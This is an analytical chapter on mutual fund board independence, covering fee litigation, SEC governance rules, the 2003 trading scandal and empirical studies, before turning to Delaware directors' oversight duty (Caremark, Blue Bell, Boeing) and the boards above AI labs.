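The Supreme Court first considered the role of funds' independent directors in *Burks v. Lasker* in 1979. A fund called Fundamental Investors had bought $20 million of short-term debt from the Penn Central railroad, which went bankrupt in 1970. Shareholders sued the fund's adviser, Anchor, and several directors. Five disinterested directors then hired Stanley Fuld, formerly New York's chief judge, to investigate. Counsel told the Supreme Court that Fuld found no violation by Anchor or the directors, and that the five questioned him and deliberated without contact with Anchor.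 The five directors decided the lawsuit was not in the fund's interest and asked the trial court to dismiss it.

The Supreme Court held that independent directors may end such a suit if state law allows it and the result is consistent with the Investment Company Act. Congress had made these directors "independent watchdogs" over the adviser, so the justices saw no reason to assume that directors could never be trusted with this decision. But the Court noted that directors cannot end a suit brought under section 36(b), the 1970 provision that lets shareholders sue over the adviser's fee.

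### Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch: the test for an excessive fee

Merrill Lynch Ready Assets Trust was a money market fund, which holds short-term debt and works much like a bank account. It grew from $288 million in April 1977 to over $19 billion in September 1981. Two shareholders sued over the adviser's fee, arguing that Merrill Lynch should have passed on more of the savings from that growth. In *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management, Inc.* (1982), Judge Mansfield affirmed the trial judge's decision for the adviser.

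Under Mansfield's test, an adviser breaches its duty only if its fee is out of all reasonable proportion to the work it does for the fund and arm's-length bargaining could not have produced it. Bargaining is at arm's length when neither side controls the other and each can walk away. Judges and lawyers usually list six factors from the opinion:

- the nature and quality of the adviser's services, including the fund's returns
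- the cost of those services and the adviser's profit on them
- indirect ("fall-out") benefits, such as fund customers who also buy other products from the adviser's parent company
- economies of scale, and whether the adviser shares them by lowering the rate as the fund grows
- the fees that comparable funds pay
- the independence and conscientiousness of the directors, including how well informed they were

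An adviser's profit on a fund is hard to measure. Merrill's brokers processed about 30,000 of the fund's orders a day, and estimates from three studies ranged from $2.02 to $7.50 an order, or roughly $15 million to $56 million over a year of 250 working days. The adviser's whole fee in 1980 was about $33 million, so Merrill Lynch either made a healthy profit on the fund or lost money, depending on the study. The lowest estimate assumed that the brokerage would have had most of the costs anyway, while the highest spread the cost of the whole operation over all its business.

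The fund's board did better on the last factor. Six of its eight trustees (the directors of a trust) were independent and had their own lawyer. Between 1977 and 1979 they negotiated a fee schedule that charged 0.50% on the first $500 million of assets and gradually less on larger amounts, down to 0.275% above $2.5 billion. A flat 0.50% on the fund's average assets in 1980 would have cost almost $56 million, so the schedule saved shareholders about $22 million that year. This is some of the better evidence in the court records that a board can bargain, although it doesn't show whether a truly independent buyer would have got a lower price.

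Mansfield was wary of relying on other funds' fees, because funds can't easily change advisers and those fees might not come from real bargaining either. He also declined to compare the fund with pension plans, which don't have thousands of customers moving money in and out every day. Irving Gartenberg, one of the two shareholders, sued again over essentially the same claim and lost again in 1984.

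### Jones v. Harris: does competition hold fees down?

For 25 years other courts generally followed *Gartenberg*. Then three shareholders of the Oakmark funds sued the funds' adviser, Harris Associates, which charged the funds far more than it charged clients it did not control. Harris had created the funds in 1991, and their board had rehired it every year since.

The funds paid Harris 1% a year on the first $2 billion of assets. Harris's independent clients, such as pension funds, paid roughly 0.5% on the first $500 million and 0.33% above that. On $2 billion, a fund would pay $20 million a year and an independent client about $7.5 million. For someone with $10,000 invested, the difference is about $60 a year.

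The board knew about the gap between the funds' fees and those Harris charged its other clients. According to a brief from the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, which argued for deference to boards, the trustees had reviewed those other clients' fees, the fees of similar funds, the funds' performance and the services Harris provided. In 2007 the trial judge applied *Gartenberg* and ruled for Harris without a trial.

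In May 2008 a panel of the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed that Harris should win but rejected the *Gartenberg* test. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a fiduciary must "make full disclosure and play no tricks" but faces no cap on its pay. If the adviser told the directors all the relevant facts and did not obstruct their negotiations, a court did not need to ask whether the fee was reasonable (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). The only exception was a fee so unusual that a judge would infer deceit or a complete failure by the directors to do their job.

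Easterbrook relied on competition to limit fees, reasoning that high fees should drive investors away and reduce the adviser's income. He considered markets better than judges at determining what an adviser is worth. The panel also suggested that mutual funds might require more work than pension plans, and pointed out that the Oakmark funds had grown faster than most.

In August 2008, the Seventh Circuit refused the shareholders' request for the full court to rehear *Jerry Jones v. Harris Associates*. Judge Richard Posner dissented, joined by four colleagues. He agreed that an adviser loses money if high fees drive investors away, but questioned whether high fees have that effect. Boards across American business seemed to him to have weak incentives to limit executives' pay, and he saw the same problem in funds. He cited research by Camelia Kuhnen, who found that directors and advisers with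 past connections tended to hire each other, and that better-connected advisers collected more from their funds.

Posner objected most sharply to Easterbrook's choice of comparison. The panel would judge whether a fee was unusual only by comparing it with what other fund advisers charged. If most fund boards are weak, most of those fees are already too high, and each one makes the others look normal. The fees Harris charged its independent clients offered a comparison from outside that system, but the panel had dismissed it by suggesting that funds required extra work, which Posner considered speculation. He nonetheless accepted that Harris might deserve to win.

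On this point Posner had the better argument. Competition limits fees somewhat, but few people would sell a $10,000 investment to save $60 a year. The difference in price does not by itself prove overcharging. Only evidence about the actual services and their costs could show how much of the $12.5 million was justified, and Easterbrook's rule would not have required a judge to examine that evidence.

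### The Supreme Court's rule

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Easterbrook's rule in *Jones v. Harris Associates* on March 30, 2010. Justice Alito's opinion (2010) adopted the *Gartenberg* test, which the federal government had supported. The Court left it to Congress to resolve the argument about whether competition works.

The Supreme Court gave clearer instructions about boards. A judge must consider both the directors' procedure and the substance of their decision. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief in the case, the directors' approval deserves "considerable weight" if their process was "robust", even where the judge might have weighed the factors differently. If the process was deficient or the adviser withheld important information, the judge must take a "more rigorous look" at the fee, as quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms Standard Governing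 Mutual Fund Shareholder Challenges* (2010).

The Court allowed comparisons with the fees charged to pension funds and other institutional clients, but only as far as the services are similar. Ropes & Gray (2010), the law firm that represented Harris, emphasized that a shareholder needs to show a large fee gap that different services cannot explain, plus other evidence that the fee is outside the range of arm's-length bargaining. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote in a separate opinion, described by the Federalist Society, that the Court had not endorsed a "free-ranging judicial fairness review of fees".

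The case then went back to the Seventh Circuit, which misfiled the parties' papers, forgot about them, and finally ruled for Harris in *Jerry Jones v. Harris Associates* (2015). Four facts were undisputed: Harris charged about as much as advisers to comparable funds, it had given the directors accurate information, its rates fell as the funds grew, and the funds' returns after fees were better than average. The court thought the comparable fees and above-average returns were enough, because fees at other fund companies showed the "bargaining range" and Harris had delivered value for money.

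The shareholders had also complained that one supposedly disinterested trustee, Victor Morgenstern, was owed deferred pay that could shrink if Harris missed its revenue targets. The court had rejected that argument in 2008 and did not reopen it. It added that a flaw in the board's process does not by itself violate section 36(b), because the question is whether the fee was excessive.

The shareholders' comparison with the fees Harris charged its other clients also failed, because they had no evidence that those clients received the same services or cost Harris the same to serve. The court therefore used other funds' fees to measure the bargaining range, the comparison that had worried both Mansfield and Posner.

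### Fifty years without a win

Investors have fared badly in suits under section 36(b), and in August 2021 a securities-law newsletter described their record as a "Fifty-Year Losing Streak". Posner's dissent quotes a 2001 casebook by James Cox and colleagues, which reported that suits after *Gartenberg* had ended "almost uniformly in judgments for the defendants". Investors kept losing after the Supreme Court's decision. At least five cases went to full trial between 2016 and 2020, against AXA, Hartford, BlackRock, Calamos and Great-West, and the adviser won all five.

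The BlackRock case shows how hard it is to prove a fee excessive by comparing it with what other clients pay. BlackRock also managed portfolios for funds set up by other companies, and charged them less than its own funds. Those clients resembled its own funds much more closely than a pension plan would. But BlackRock persuaded the judge that it did considerably more for its own funds, including supervising other service providers and supporting the board, and that those funds' directors had reviewed the fees carefully.

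Settlements have led to more changes than judgments have. Cox and colleagues mention some notable settlements in which advisers agreed to lower their future rates. Such a deal helps investors who stay in the fund but not those who sold their shares before the settlement. An adviser may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement doesn't prove that the old fee was unlawful.

The fund industry reads the record as evidence that boards do their job. A statement IDC published after the 2010 decision said that the *Gartenberg* standard had served shareholders well and that the cost of investing had fallen by half in 20 years. Courts may also see few outrageous fees because directors negotiate with the threat of a lawsuit in mind. If so, the standard could help keep fees down even though advisers never fail it.

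The outcomes of lawsuits over fund fees don't show whether advisers in general have held their fees down. Suppose every large fund pays 0.6% when real bargaining would produce 0.4%. A judge who compares one fund with the others will find its fee ordinary, and the adviser will win every time, just as it would if 0.6% were a fair price. Falling average costs don't settle the question either, because investors can lower their average cost by moving to cheaper funds even if no board wins a reduction. Statistical studies are needed to test whether boards with more independent directors obtain lower fees.

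Shareholders' losing streak is therefore better evidence of a demanding standard than of good boards. A shareholder has to prove that a fee is outside the range that bargaining could produce. That is very hard, though not quite impossible, to prove in an industry where few funds ever bargain with a second adviser.

The litigation has probably done more to shape what boards ask for. Ropes & Gray noted in 2010 that SEC disclosure rules had essentially made the *Gartenberg* factors part of the annual review. The firm's *Reza Comments on Tweaks in 15(c) Process in Board IQ Article* (2011) reported that boards were requesting more information about what advisers charged institutional clients. Advisers have a good reason to provide this information if they want a judge to defer to the board.

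### What happens when the board is uninformed

The penalty for keeping directors uninformed has weakened since the 1970s. In *Moses* and *Fogel*, advisers who failed to inform directors were liable for the commissions the fund could have recovered. In a fee case today, such an adviser loses the benefit of the board's approval, but shareholders must still prove that the fee itself was excessive.

Shareholders sued the adviser Ameriprise over its fees, and in 2009 a federal appeals court in St. Louis found evidence that Ameriprise had obscured from its funds' board how much less it charged institutional clients. The court sent the case back. After the Supreme Court decided *Jones*, the trial judge again ruled for Ameriprise, and in 2012 the same appeals court agreed. It held that even without deference to the board, the shareholders had not shown that the fee was outside the range of arm's-length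 bargaining.

Judges do not defer to directors merely because they are independent. The directors in *Fogel* had the SEC's whole report, but their decision did not protect the adviser, because the only person who had explained the report to them owned part of the adviser and told them to ignore the relevant part. The Oakmark trustees knew what Harris charged its other clients when they voted, and the courts counted their approval in Harris's favor.

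## 2001 to 2026: rules for an independent majority and the evidence on its effects

The SEC believed that boards with more independent directors serve shareholders better, although lawsuits could not show whether they do. Between 2001 and 2004, the SEC twice raised the share of independent directors that most funds needed. A court struck down the second increase, but most boards had already adopted it. In these rules, and in most of the research on them, an independent director is one who is not an interested person under section 2(a)(19).

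### How the SEC got its majority

Congress had set the 40% minimum in the statute, so the SEC could not replace it with a higher number, but it could attach conditions to the exemptions it granted. The Investment Company Act bans many dealings between a fund and its adviser's affiliates, and the SEC had written rules that allowed some of them if the directors approved. In InvestmentNews' *Myths about the Investment Company Act on its 75th anniversary* (2015), Matthew Fink, a former president of the industry's trade association, counted only four powers that the Act itself gave directors: approving the advisory contract, approving the underwriting contract, choosing the auditor and valuing the fund's securities. Most of their later duties came from SEC rules.

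The SEC's *Role of Independent Directors of Investment Companies* (2001) added three conditions to ten of these exemptions. The ten let a fund, for example, spend its own assets on selling its shares, merge with a sister fund, trade securities with another client of its adviser, or pay commissions to a broker the adviser owns. A fund could in theory operate without any of them, but SEC staff later estimated that about 90% of funds relied on at least one.

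The first condition required independent directors to make up a majority of the board. Some commenters on the proposal saw no need for it, because each exemption already required the independent directors to approve some of the fund's activities separately. The SEC answered that a majority controls the fund's "corporate machinery". Such a majority can call meetings, elect officers and ask shareholders for their votes without the adviser's consent.

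On the ten-member board described earlier, with six insiders, the four independent directors could refuse to renew the adviser's contract but could not cancel it. If six of the ten directors are independent, they can cancel it themselves on 60 days' notice, but they must still find another manager for the money, which in practice is harder than cancelling the contract.

Under the second condition, independent directors had to choose and nominate any new independent directors. An adviser could suggest names only if the directors invited it to. The SEC cited the law professor Kenneth Scott, who wrote that a director's independence reflects "how you got on the board and how you can be taken off". But the condition applied only to future vacancies. Directors whom the adviser had recruited kept their seats and chose their own successors, so an adviser could still influence a board after losing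 control of nominations.

Under the third condition, any lawyer the independent directors used had to be independent of the adviser, though the SEC did not require them to hire one. If the lawyer had worked for the adviser in the past two fiscal years, the directors had to decide whether that work was limited enough not to affect the advice, and record their reasons in the minutes. Most fund management companies opposed this condition, as did a number of independent directors and their lawyers. Some argued that it would keep the best large law firms from advising boards. The SEC worried that a lawyer who also represented the adviser might be reluctant to recommend something the adviser opposed. In *Fogel*, an extreme example, the directors had relied on the adviser's own general counsel.

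The majority condition took effect in July 2002. Most funds already had an independent majority, so they did not have to change their boards to meet it. The SEC had also considered requiring two-thirds, which an industry advisory group recommended as good practice, but it chose a simple majority, which most commenters supported.

### The trading scandal of 2003

In August 2003 the fund industry thought well of its boards. Phillips (2003), in *Mutual Fund Independent Directors*, a paper for the industry's trade association, asked whether fund boards might be a model for the rest of corporate America after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Phillips counted two SEC enforcement actions against funds or their advisers in fiscal 2002, compared with 163 against other companies for false financial statements. He also quoted Paul Roye, who ran fund regulation at the SEC and in June had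 called independent directors one of the main reasons funds had avoided scandal.

In September 2003, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, announced a settlement with the hedge fund Canary Capital. Canary had traded in and out of mutual funds in two ways that took money from the funds' other shareholders.

One was late trading. A mutual fund normally calculates its share price once a day, at 4 p.m. in New York, and an order that arrives later should get the next day's price. A late trader illegally gets the same day's price after hearing the evening's news.

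The other was market timing, which is rapid trading to exploit out-of-date prices. Suppose a fund holds Japanese shares. Tokyo closes about 14 hours before the fund sets its price, and good news in the meantime may make fund shares priced at $10.00 worth $10.20. A trader who buys a million fund shares for $10 million and sells them the next day makes almost $200,000. If the fund already had 100 million shares outstanding, someone with $10,000 in it loses about $2. Timing is not illegal in itself, but many funds told investors that they discouraged it.

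An adviser could gain from allowing market timing. The SEC's *Investment Company Governance* (2004) summarizes several of the resulting cases. Alliance Capital let chosen investors time its funds in return for "sticky assets", money they agreed to leave in place and on which Alliance could earn fees. Strong Capital let a hedge fund time some Strong funds and gave it private information about their holdings. Strong's chairman also frequently traded Strong funds, including one he managed. Pilgrim Baxter's principal had a large stake in a hedge fund that was timing a fund he ran. Several Putnam employees had traded funds they managed.

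In most of these cases the boards seem not to have known. The SEC found that Strong and Pilgrim Baxter had failed to tell their funds' boards about the conflicts. Two SEC commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, described this as a common feature of the cases. Bank of America's Nations Funds were an exception. Spitzer's office said their directors had approved an arrangement that let Canary continue market timing. The bank's settlement required directors involved in that decision to leave the board.

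In June 2003, SEC staff told Congress that almost all funds had a majority of directors who were independent by the statutory test. Nearly 60% of funds already met the standard of 75% independent directors that the SEC would soon propose. But even an independent majority has no reason to call a meeting about trades it doesn't know about.

Canary paid $40 million to settle. Alliance agreed to pay $250 million and to cut its fund fees by 20% for five years. Bank of America and FleetBoston, which were about to merge, agreed to a combined $675 million, including $160 million in lower fees.

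The fee cuts divided the regulators. Spitzer insisted on them, while the SEC said in a statement accompanying the Alliance settlement that the best way to get fair fees was through "vigorous, independent and diligent mutual fund boards" and well-informed investors. But Spitzer had just obtained a larger cut from Alliance than its funds' boards had. In the 1960s, too, the SEC had found that most fee reductions followed outside pressure.

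### Three-quarters of the board and the chair

The SEC responded with two main changes. In December 2003 it required each fund to have a chief compliance officer who reports directly to the board. This targeted what had gone wrong by giving directors a source of information other than the executives who were making the deals. In July 2004 the SEC gave funds that used any of the ten exemptions until January 2006 to have an independent chair and a board that was at least 75% independent.

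One reason the SEC gave for going beyond a bare majority was that independent directors could be outnumbered at a meeting if one or two of them were absent. It also thought that a chair sets the agenda and the tone of the discussion, and that an executive of the adviser serving as chair "cannot serve two masters". James McMonagle, an independent director, wrote to the SEC that his board had moved its contract to a different adviser, and that he was sure it would not have done so without an independent chair. His letter is a rare account of a board using its greatest power, replacing the adviser, but it is one director's view of one decision.

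Supporters of the rule also pointed out that most of the fund families in the scandal had chairs from management. Glassman and Atkins, who voted against the rule, replied that about 80% of the funds involved had inside chairs, but so did about 80% of all fund firms. If inside chairs made misconduct more likely, their share among the offenders should have been higher than in the industry. Putnam's funds had an independent chairman, John Hill, and he did not prevent the trading. At Strong, however, the funds' chairman was himself making trades that the board needed to know about.

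There was little research on independent chairs. Fidelity, whose funds had a management chair, paid for a study by Geoffrey Bobroff and Thomas Mack. They found better performance at funds with management chairs, but warned that other differences, such as the large number of independent chairs at bank-run funds, might explain it. Their results on expenses depended on how they measured them. By one method, funds with independent chairs had slightly lower expenses, though the difference was not statistically significant, and by another they had higher expenses. John Bogle, the founder of Vanguard, looked at the same data and saw slightly better returns at lower cost under independent chairs. The SEC called the evidence "limited and conflicting" and relied on its own experience and the comments it had received.

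Glassman and Atkins thought this was backwards, and that a regulator who wants to overturn existing practice should first show that the change will help. They asked why the SEC had not waited to see the effects of the 2002 majority rule. They also pointed out that the SEC itself had distinguished "legal" independence from "real" independence. If that was the problem, they argued, the definition of an interested person needed fixing, and adding directors who met a weak definition would not help much. This point deserved more attention than the SEC gave it, although the SEC could change the percentage on its own but needed Congress to change the definition.

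The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and in June 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the SEC had the authority to impose both conditions but had not properly considered their costs. The court also faulted the SEC for ignoring the two dissenters' alternative of requiring each fund to disclose prominently whether its chair was independent. The SEC readopted the same rule eight days later without asking for new comments.

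The Chamber sued again and won in April 2006. According to the SEC's *Investment Company Governance Technical Amendments* (2026), the court found that the SEC had relied on materials without giving the public a chance to comment on them. The court canceled the 75% and chair requirements, effective that July. The SEC asked for more comments twice in 2006 but never readopted the requirements.

It also left them in the published text of the rule for another 20 years. The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Adopts Technical Amendments to Fund Governance Requirements* (2026) notes that they were unenforceable all that time. The SEC deleted them in August 2026 under its chairman, Paul Atkins, one of the two who dissented in 2004.

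Funds that use the exemptions must now meet six standards. The first three date from 2001. Independent directors must make up a majority of the board, they must nominate any new independent directors, and any lawyer they use must also be independent. The other three were added in 2004 and remain in force. The board must evaluate its own performance every year, and the independent directors must meet at least once a quarter without insiders and have the authority to hire staff and experts.

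### Fund boards at the end of 2024

Most boards went further than the law required. In 1996, independent directors held at least three-quarters of the seats at 46% of fund complexes (groups of funds under one adviser). The Independent Directors Council puts the share at 71% for 2004 and, in its *Overview of Fund Governance Practices, 1994–2024* (2025), at 89% for the end of 2024. The share with an independent chair rose from 43% in 2004 to 72%. The council thinks regulators' attention probably explains the jump in 2004, so a rule that failed in court may still have changed many boards.

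Other signs of independence are common. At 95% of complexes, the independent directors have a lawyer who does not also act for the adviser, up from 64% in 1998. About 98% of independent directors have never worked for the complex. The council that runs the survey belongs to the industry's trade association. Different complexes answer the survey each time, so small changes mean little, and it does not measure friendship between directors and advisers.

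The workload has grown too. In 2024 the average independent director oversaw 61 funds with $290 billion in assets, compared with 26 funds in 1998. The medians were much lower, at 31 funds and $43 billion, because a few very large complexes pulled up the averages. Boards at 57% of complexes held only four regular meetings a year, although committees met more often. A director with 61 funds has to consider dozens of contracts every year and can hardly study each one from scratch.

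On October 27, 2026, the Mutual Fund Directors Forum (2026) reported that the SEC had proposed to relieve fund directors of some routine work. The proposal covers cross-trades of bonds and similar securities, in which a fund sells directly to another client of the same adviser. Cross-trades avoid dealers' charges, but an adviser could use them to favor one client over another. Directors must now approve changes to the cross-trading procedures and determine at least quarterly that all the trades complied with them. The proposal would drop both requirements and leave cross-trades to the fund's general compliance program.

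The trade association, the Investment Company Institute, had asked for something similar. Its *Cross-Trading Reform* suggested that boards get a summary at least once a year and rely on the compliance officer's word that trades had followed the procedures. That is a sensible use of directors' time if the officer is good and willing to bring them bad news, but it also makes them more dependent on one person.

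Another October 2026 proposal, by contrast, would let more advisers take a share of a fund's gains as their fee. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum noted that this would give boards significant new duties. An adviser who shares in the gains but not the losses has a reason to take more risk, so directors would have to monitor that risk as well as the size of the fee.

### Do more independent directors lower fees?

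*Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Tufano and Sevick, 1997) compared the fees of funds with different boards, using 1992 data on funds from the 50 largest sponsors. Fees were lower where independent directors held a larger share of the seats and where boards were smaller.

The SEC would have hoped for this result, but it has at least two explanations. Independent directors may bargain fees down, or an adviser that already charges little may be happy to have many independent directors because it has nothing to fear from them. In the second case, forcing a high-fee adviser to add independent directors would not lower its fees. Researchers can allow for a fund's size and type, but they cannot easily measure an adviser's attitude toward the fund's shareholders.

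Tufano and Sevick also found lower fees at funds whose directors sat on a larger share of the sponsor's other boards. A director with many seats negotiates fees on more money at once and learns what the adviser charges its other funds. The finding fits this explanation better than critics' frequent view that a director with dozens of seats at one firm is beholden to it, although fund complexes that use one board for everything may simply cost less to run.

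The same study contains weaker evidence that fees were higher where independent directors were paid more. High pay might make directors reluctant to annoy the adviser, or they might be paid more because the job is harder. Pay varies enough for either explanation to be plausible. Glassman and Atkins cited a survey in which median pay for 2002 was $113,000 in the 50 largest fund groups and $18,000 in smaller ones.

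*Governance and Boards of Directors in Closed-End Investment Companies* (Del Guercio, Dann and Partch, 2003) found that, in closed-end funds, board features that suggested real independence were associated with lower expenses and with restructurings that benefited shareholders. Closed-end funds have a fixed number of shares, which investors can trade on an exchange but cannot redeem from the fund. As in Tufano and Sevick's study, boards were not randomly assigned to funds, so the association may not be causal.

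The evidence on misconduct is less encouraging for the SEC. In *Do Independent Directors and Chairmen Matter?*, Ferris and Yan (2007) found that neither a more independent board nor an independent chair was related to a fund family's likelihood of being caught up in the 2003 scandal, or to its funds' overall performance. Scandals are rare, so a study of one episode could miss a modest effect. But the finding is consistent with the enforcement cases, in which advisers mostly kept the misconduct from their boards.

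### Decisions that cost directors something

Fund mergers are a more direct measure of what a board does than fees are. *Board Structure, Mergers, and Shareholder Wealth* (Khorana, Tufano and Wedge, 2007) examined mergers between 1999 and 2001. When a fund merges into one from a different family, its shareholders tend to gain, but its directors usually lose their seats and the pay that goes with them. Directors who vote for such a merger are therefore usually putting the shareholders' interests ahead of their own.

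Poorly performing funds were more likely to merge into another family if more of their trustees were independent. The effect was strongest where every trustee was independent, a stricter standard than the SEC's 75%. Boards whose members stood to lose a lot of pay were less likely to approve a merger. This is probably the best evidence that the make-up of a fund board affects its decisions, because it comes from choices in which trustees had something personal to lose. However, advisers who were willing to give up a failing fund may also have been willing to accept independent boards, which could explain the link. The result on pay also shows that directors who are independent of the adviser can still have a conflict of interest, because they have a financial reason to keep their jobs.

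How directors get their seats could matter as much as how many there are. The Kuhnen research that Judge Posner cited in *Jones v. Harris* was published in 2009 as *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*. In the published version, Kuhnen found no evidence that closer ties between directors and advisers left investors better or worse off overall. Connections may help an adviser get favors, but they may also help a director learn what is going on.

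Other studies looked at how much directors invested in the funds they oversaw. *Does Skin in the Game Matter?* (2009), by Cremers, Driessen and colleagues, found that stock funds whose directors held little did significantly worse. Directors with money at stake may pay more attention, or directors may buy the funds they know are about to do well. The researchers tested for such inside knowledge and found evidence against it. *Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (2008), by Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, found that holdings depend heavily on the policy of the fund family. This calls for some caution, because a family that makes its directors invest may differ from others in many ways. In the 2024 survey, 30% of complexes required directors to own fund shares and another 30% encouraged it.

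Warner and Wu (2011), in *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?*, found that the fee rates in boards' contracts with advisers tended to fall as funds grew, so some of the savings from growth do reach shareholders, as the 1970 Congress wanted. Rates also tended to rise after good performance, but they did not fall after very poor performance.

These studies make it likely that independent directors have some good effect on fees and mergers, but none of them shows that raising a board from, say, 60% to 75% independent would lower fees. The 2004 rule could have provided a test, because it would have forced some boards to change while others already complied. But the court canceled the rule, and many boards changed on their own, presumably for reasons that also affected their fees. Now that 89% of complexes are above the 75% line, few boards below it are left to compare.

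### If shareholders can simply leave

In *Taking Exit Rights Seriously*, Morley and Curtis (2010) gave a reason to expect little from fund boards, however independent. Their argument starts from the fact that mutual fund shareholders can return their shares to the fund and receive their full share of its assets, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company have to find a buyer, who will pay less if the company is badly run.

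Suppose a fund charges 0.2% a year more than an equally good rival. An investor with $10,000 in the fund pays an extra $20 a year. If the shares traded on an exchange, buyers would expect to keep paying that $20 and would offer less for them. At an interest rate of 5%, $20 a year forever is worth $400, so the shares might sell for $9,600. The owner could not escape the $400 loss by selling, and so would have some reason to vote, complain or sue. A mutual fund investor can instead redeem the shares for $10,000 and move to the rival.

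Even an investor with $10 million in the fund, who loses $20,000 a year, would spend less by leaving than by fighting, and leaving stops the loss at once. Morley and Curtis conclude that fund investors have almost no incentive to use votes, boards or fee lawsuits, and that regulators should treat funds more like products, helping customers to compare them and to leave.

One objection is that investors can't always leave a fund freely. Some funds charge for buying or selling, and a retirement plan at work may offer only a few choices. Selling can also trigger taxes. An investor who sold a $10,000 holding that originally cost $4,000 would owe $900 on the gain at a 15% rate, equal to 45 years of the extra fee. Most of that tax would come due eventually anyway, so the cost of leaving comes from paying it early, but that is enough to make people stay.

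A more basic objection is that many investors don't notice the fee at all. Morley and Curtis can reply that investors too inattentive to leave will not vote or sue either. That is true, but a board can act without attentive shareholders. Section 15(c) makes the directors review the contract every year, whether or not anyone complains. The law professor Donald Langevoort, whom the SEC quoted in 2004, thought the case for independent directors in funds was "compelling" because funds lack active shareholder voting and hostile takeovers.

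Phillips drew a different conclusion from investors' freedom to choose, and returned to the old argument that people buy a fund for its manager. That argument is of little help in judging the price, since choosing a manager does not mean agreeing to whatever the manager charges.

If Morley and Curtis are right, independent boards should matter more in closed-end funds, where investors cannot redeem their shares. Del Guercio and colleagues found lower expenses in closed-end funds with more independent boards, which fits the theory. But Tufano and Sevick found a similar pattern in ordinary mutual funds, so the two studies do not settle whether the theory is right.

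Their argument better explains why nobody holds the directors to their job. Shareholders who can leave have little reason to find out whether a director is any good, and since 2001 independent directors have chosen their own successors at most funds. In 2026 SEC staff agreed to let funds offer shareholders a revocable standing instruction to vote for any proposal that all the independent directors support. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum (2026), which had asked for this, says the program follows one for ExxonMobil. The new program should make votes easier to collect, but shareholders who sign up rely on the directors' judgment instead of checking it.

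Fund investors can also redeem their shares, which limits how much harm a weak board can do, but the people an AI model might injure do not have this protection.

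## 1996 to 2026: company law, safety and the boards above Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Federal law reserves a vote for fund directors, but it gives the directors above Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI no such vote on releasing a model. Their obligations come mainly from state company law, which requires directors to monitor a company's central risks, and from stock exchanges, which usually require a majority of independent directors but waive that requirement if one person or group controls the company.

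### The duty to keep watch

In 1996 William Allen, a Delaware judge, reviewed the settlement of a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The directors were accused of failing to notice the payments to doctors, not of arranging them. Allen thought the claim was weak and approved the settlement, in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of such problems reaches them.

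The courts of Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, have since developed this into the duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system that reports risks to the board, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. In 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that such a breach is a form of disloyalty. This matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

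Shareholders rarely win these cases. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and directors who made an honest attempt at oversight are usually not liable even if their system failed. In the 2006 case, a bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees broke rules against money laundering. The directors won because the board had approved procedures and received regular reports on them.

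### Blue Bell: the tests the board never saw

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made almost nothing but ice cream. In 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled all of them, shut its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, and a shareholder sued.

Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in June 2019, and *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) described what the shareholder had found in the company's records. Inspectors had reported problems such as dripping condensation since 2009. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers knew, but the board's minutes for 2014 mention sanitation only once, when an executive said that an outside audit had gone well. The board met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas officials notified Blue Bell of more positive tests, but did not discuss listeria. The first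 recall came four days later.

The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule that managers must report on it. The directors answered that the company followed food regulations, inspectors visited its plants, and managers briefed them on operations. Strine replied that this showed what management did but didn't show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety. If such briefings were enough, the duty would mean nothing, because managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting.

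The shareholder also wanted to sue two executives, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and whether that claim could proceed depended on the directors' independence. Such a claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. In *Burks v. Lasker*, independent fund directors had used the same authority to end a lawsuit. To go ahead without the board, Blue Bell's shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of its 15 votes, but the trial judge found reason to doubt only seven.

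The Supreme Court also doubted the independence of W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who had retired in 2014 after 28 years at the company. Kruse's father had hired him as an assistant and promoted him, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The trial judge had considered Rankin independent, partly because he once voted against Kruse's wish to remain chairman. But Strine pointed out that voting against a friend is easier than suing one. Delaware judges could therefore consider friendship and gratitude, which section 2(a)(19) does not list among the ties that disqualify a fund director.

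### Boeing: outsiders without information

Almost all of Boeing's directors came from outside the company when two of its 737 MAX airplanes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) allowed shareholders to sue the directors. As in the Blue Bell case, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true, and no trial tested them.

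Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee handled mainly financial risk. Engineers could take safety concerns to an internal review board, which had no link to the directors. According to three people who were there when the board approved the MAX in August 2011, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The directors wanted to know how quickly and cheaply Boeing could build a rival to Airbus's new plane.

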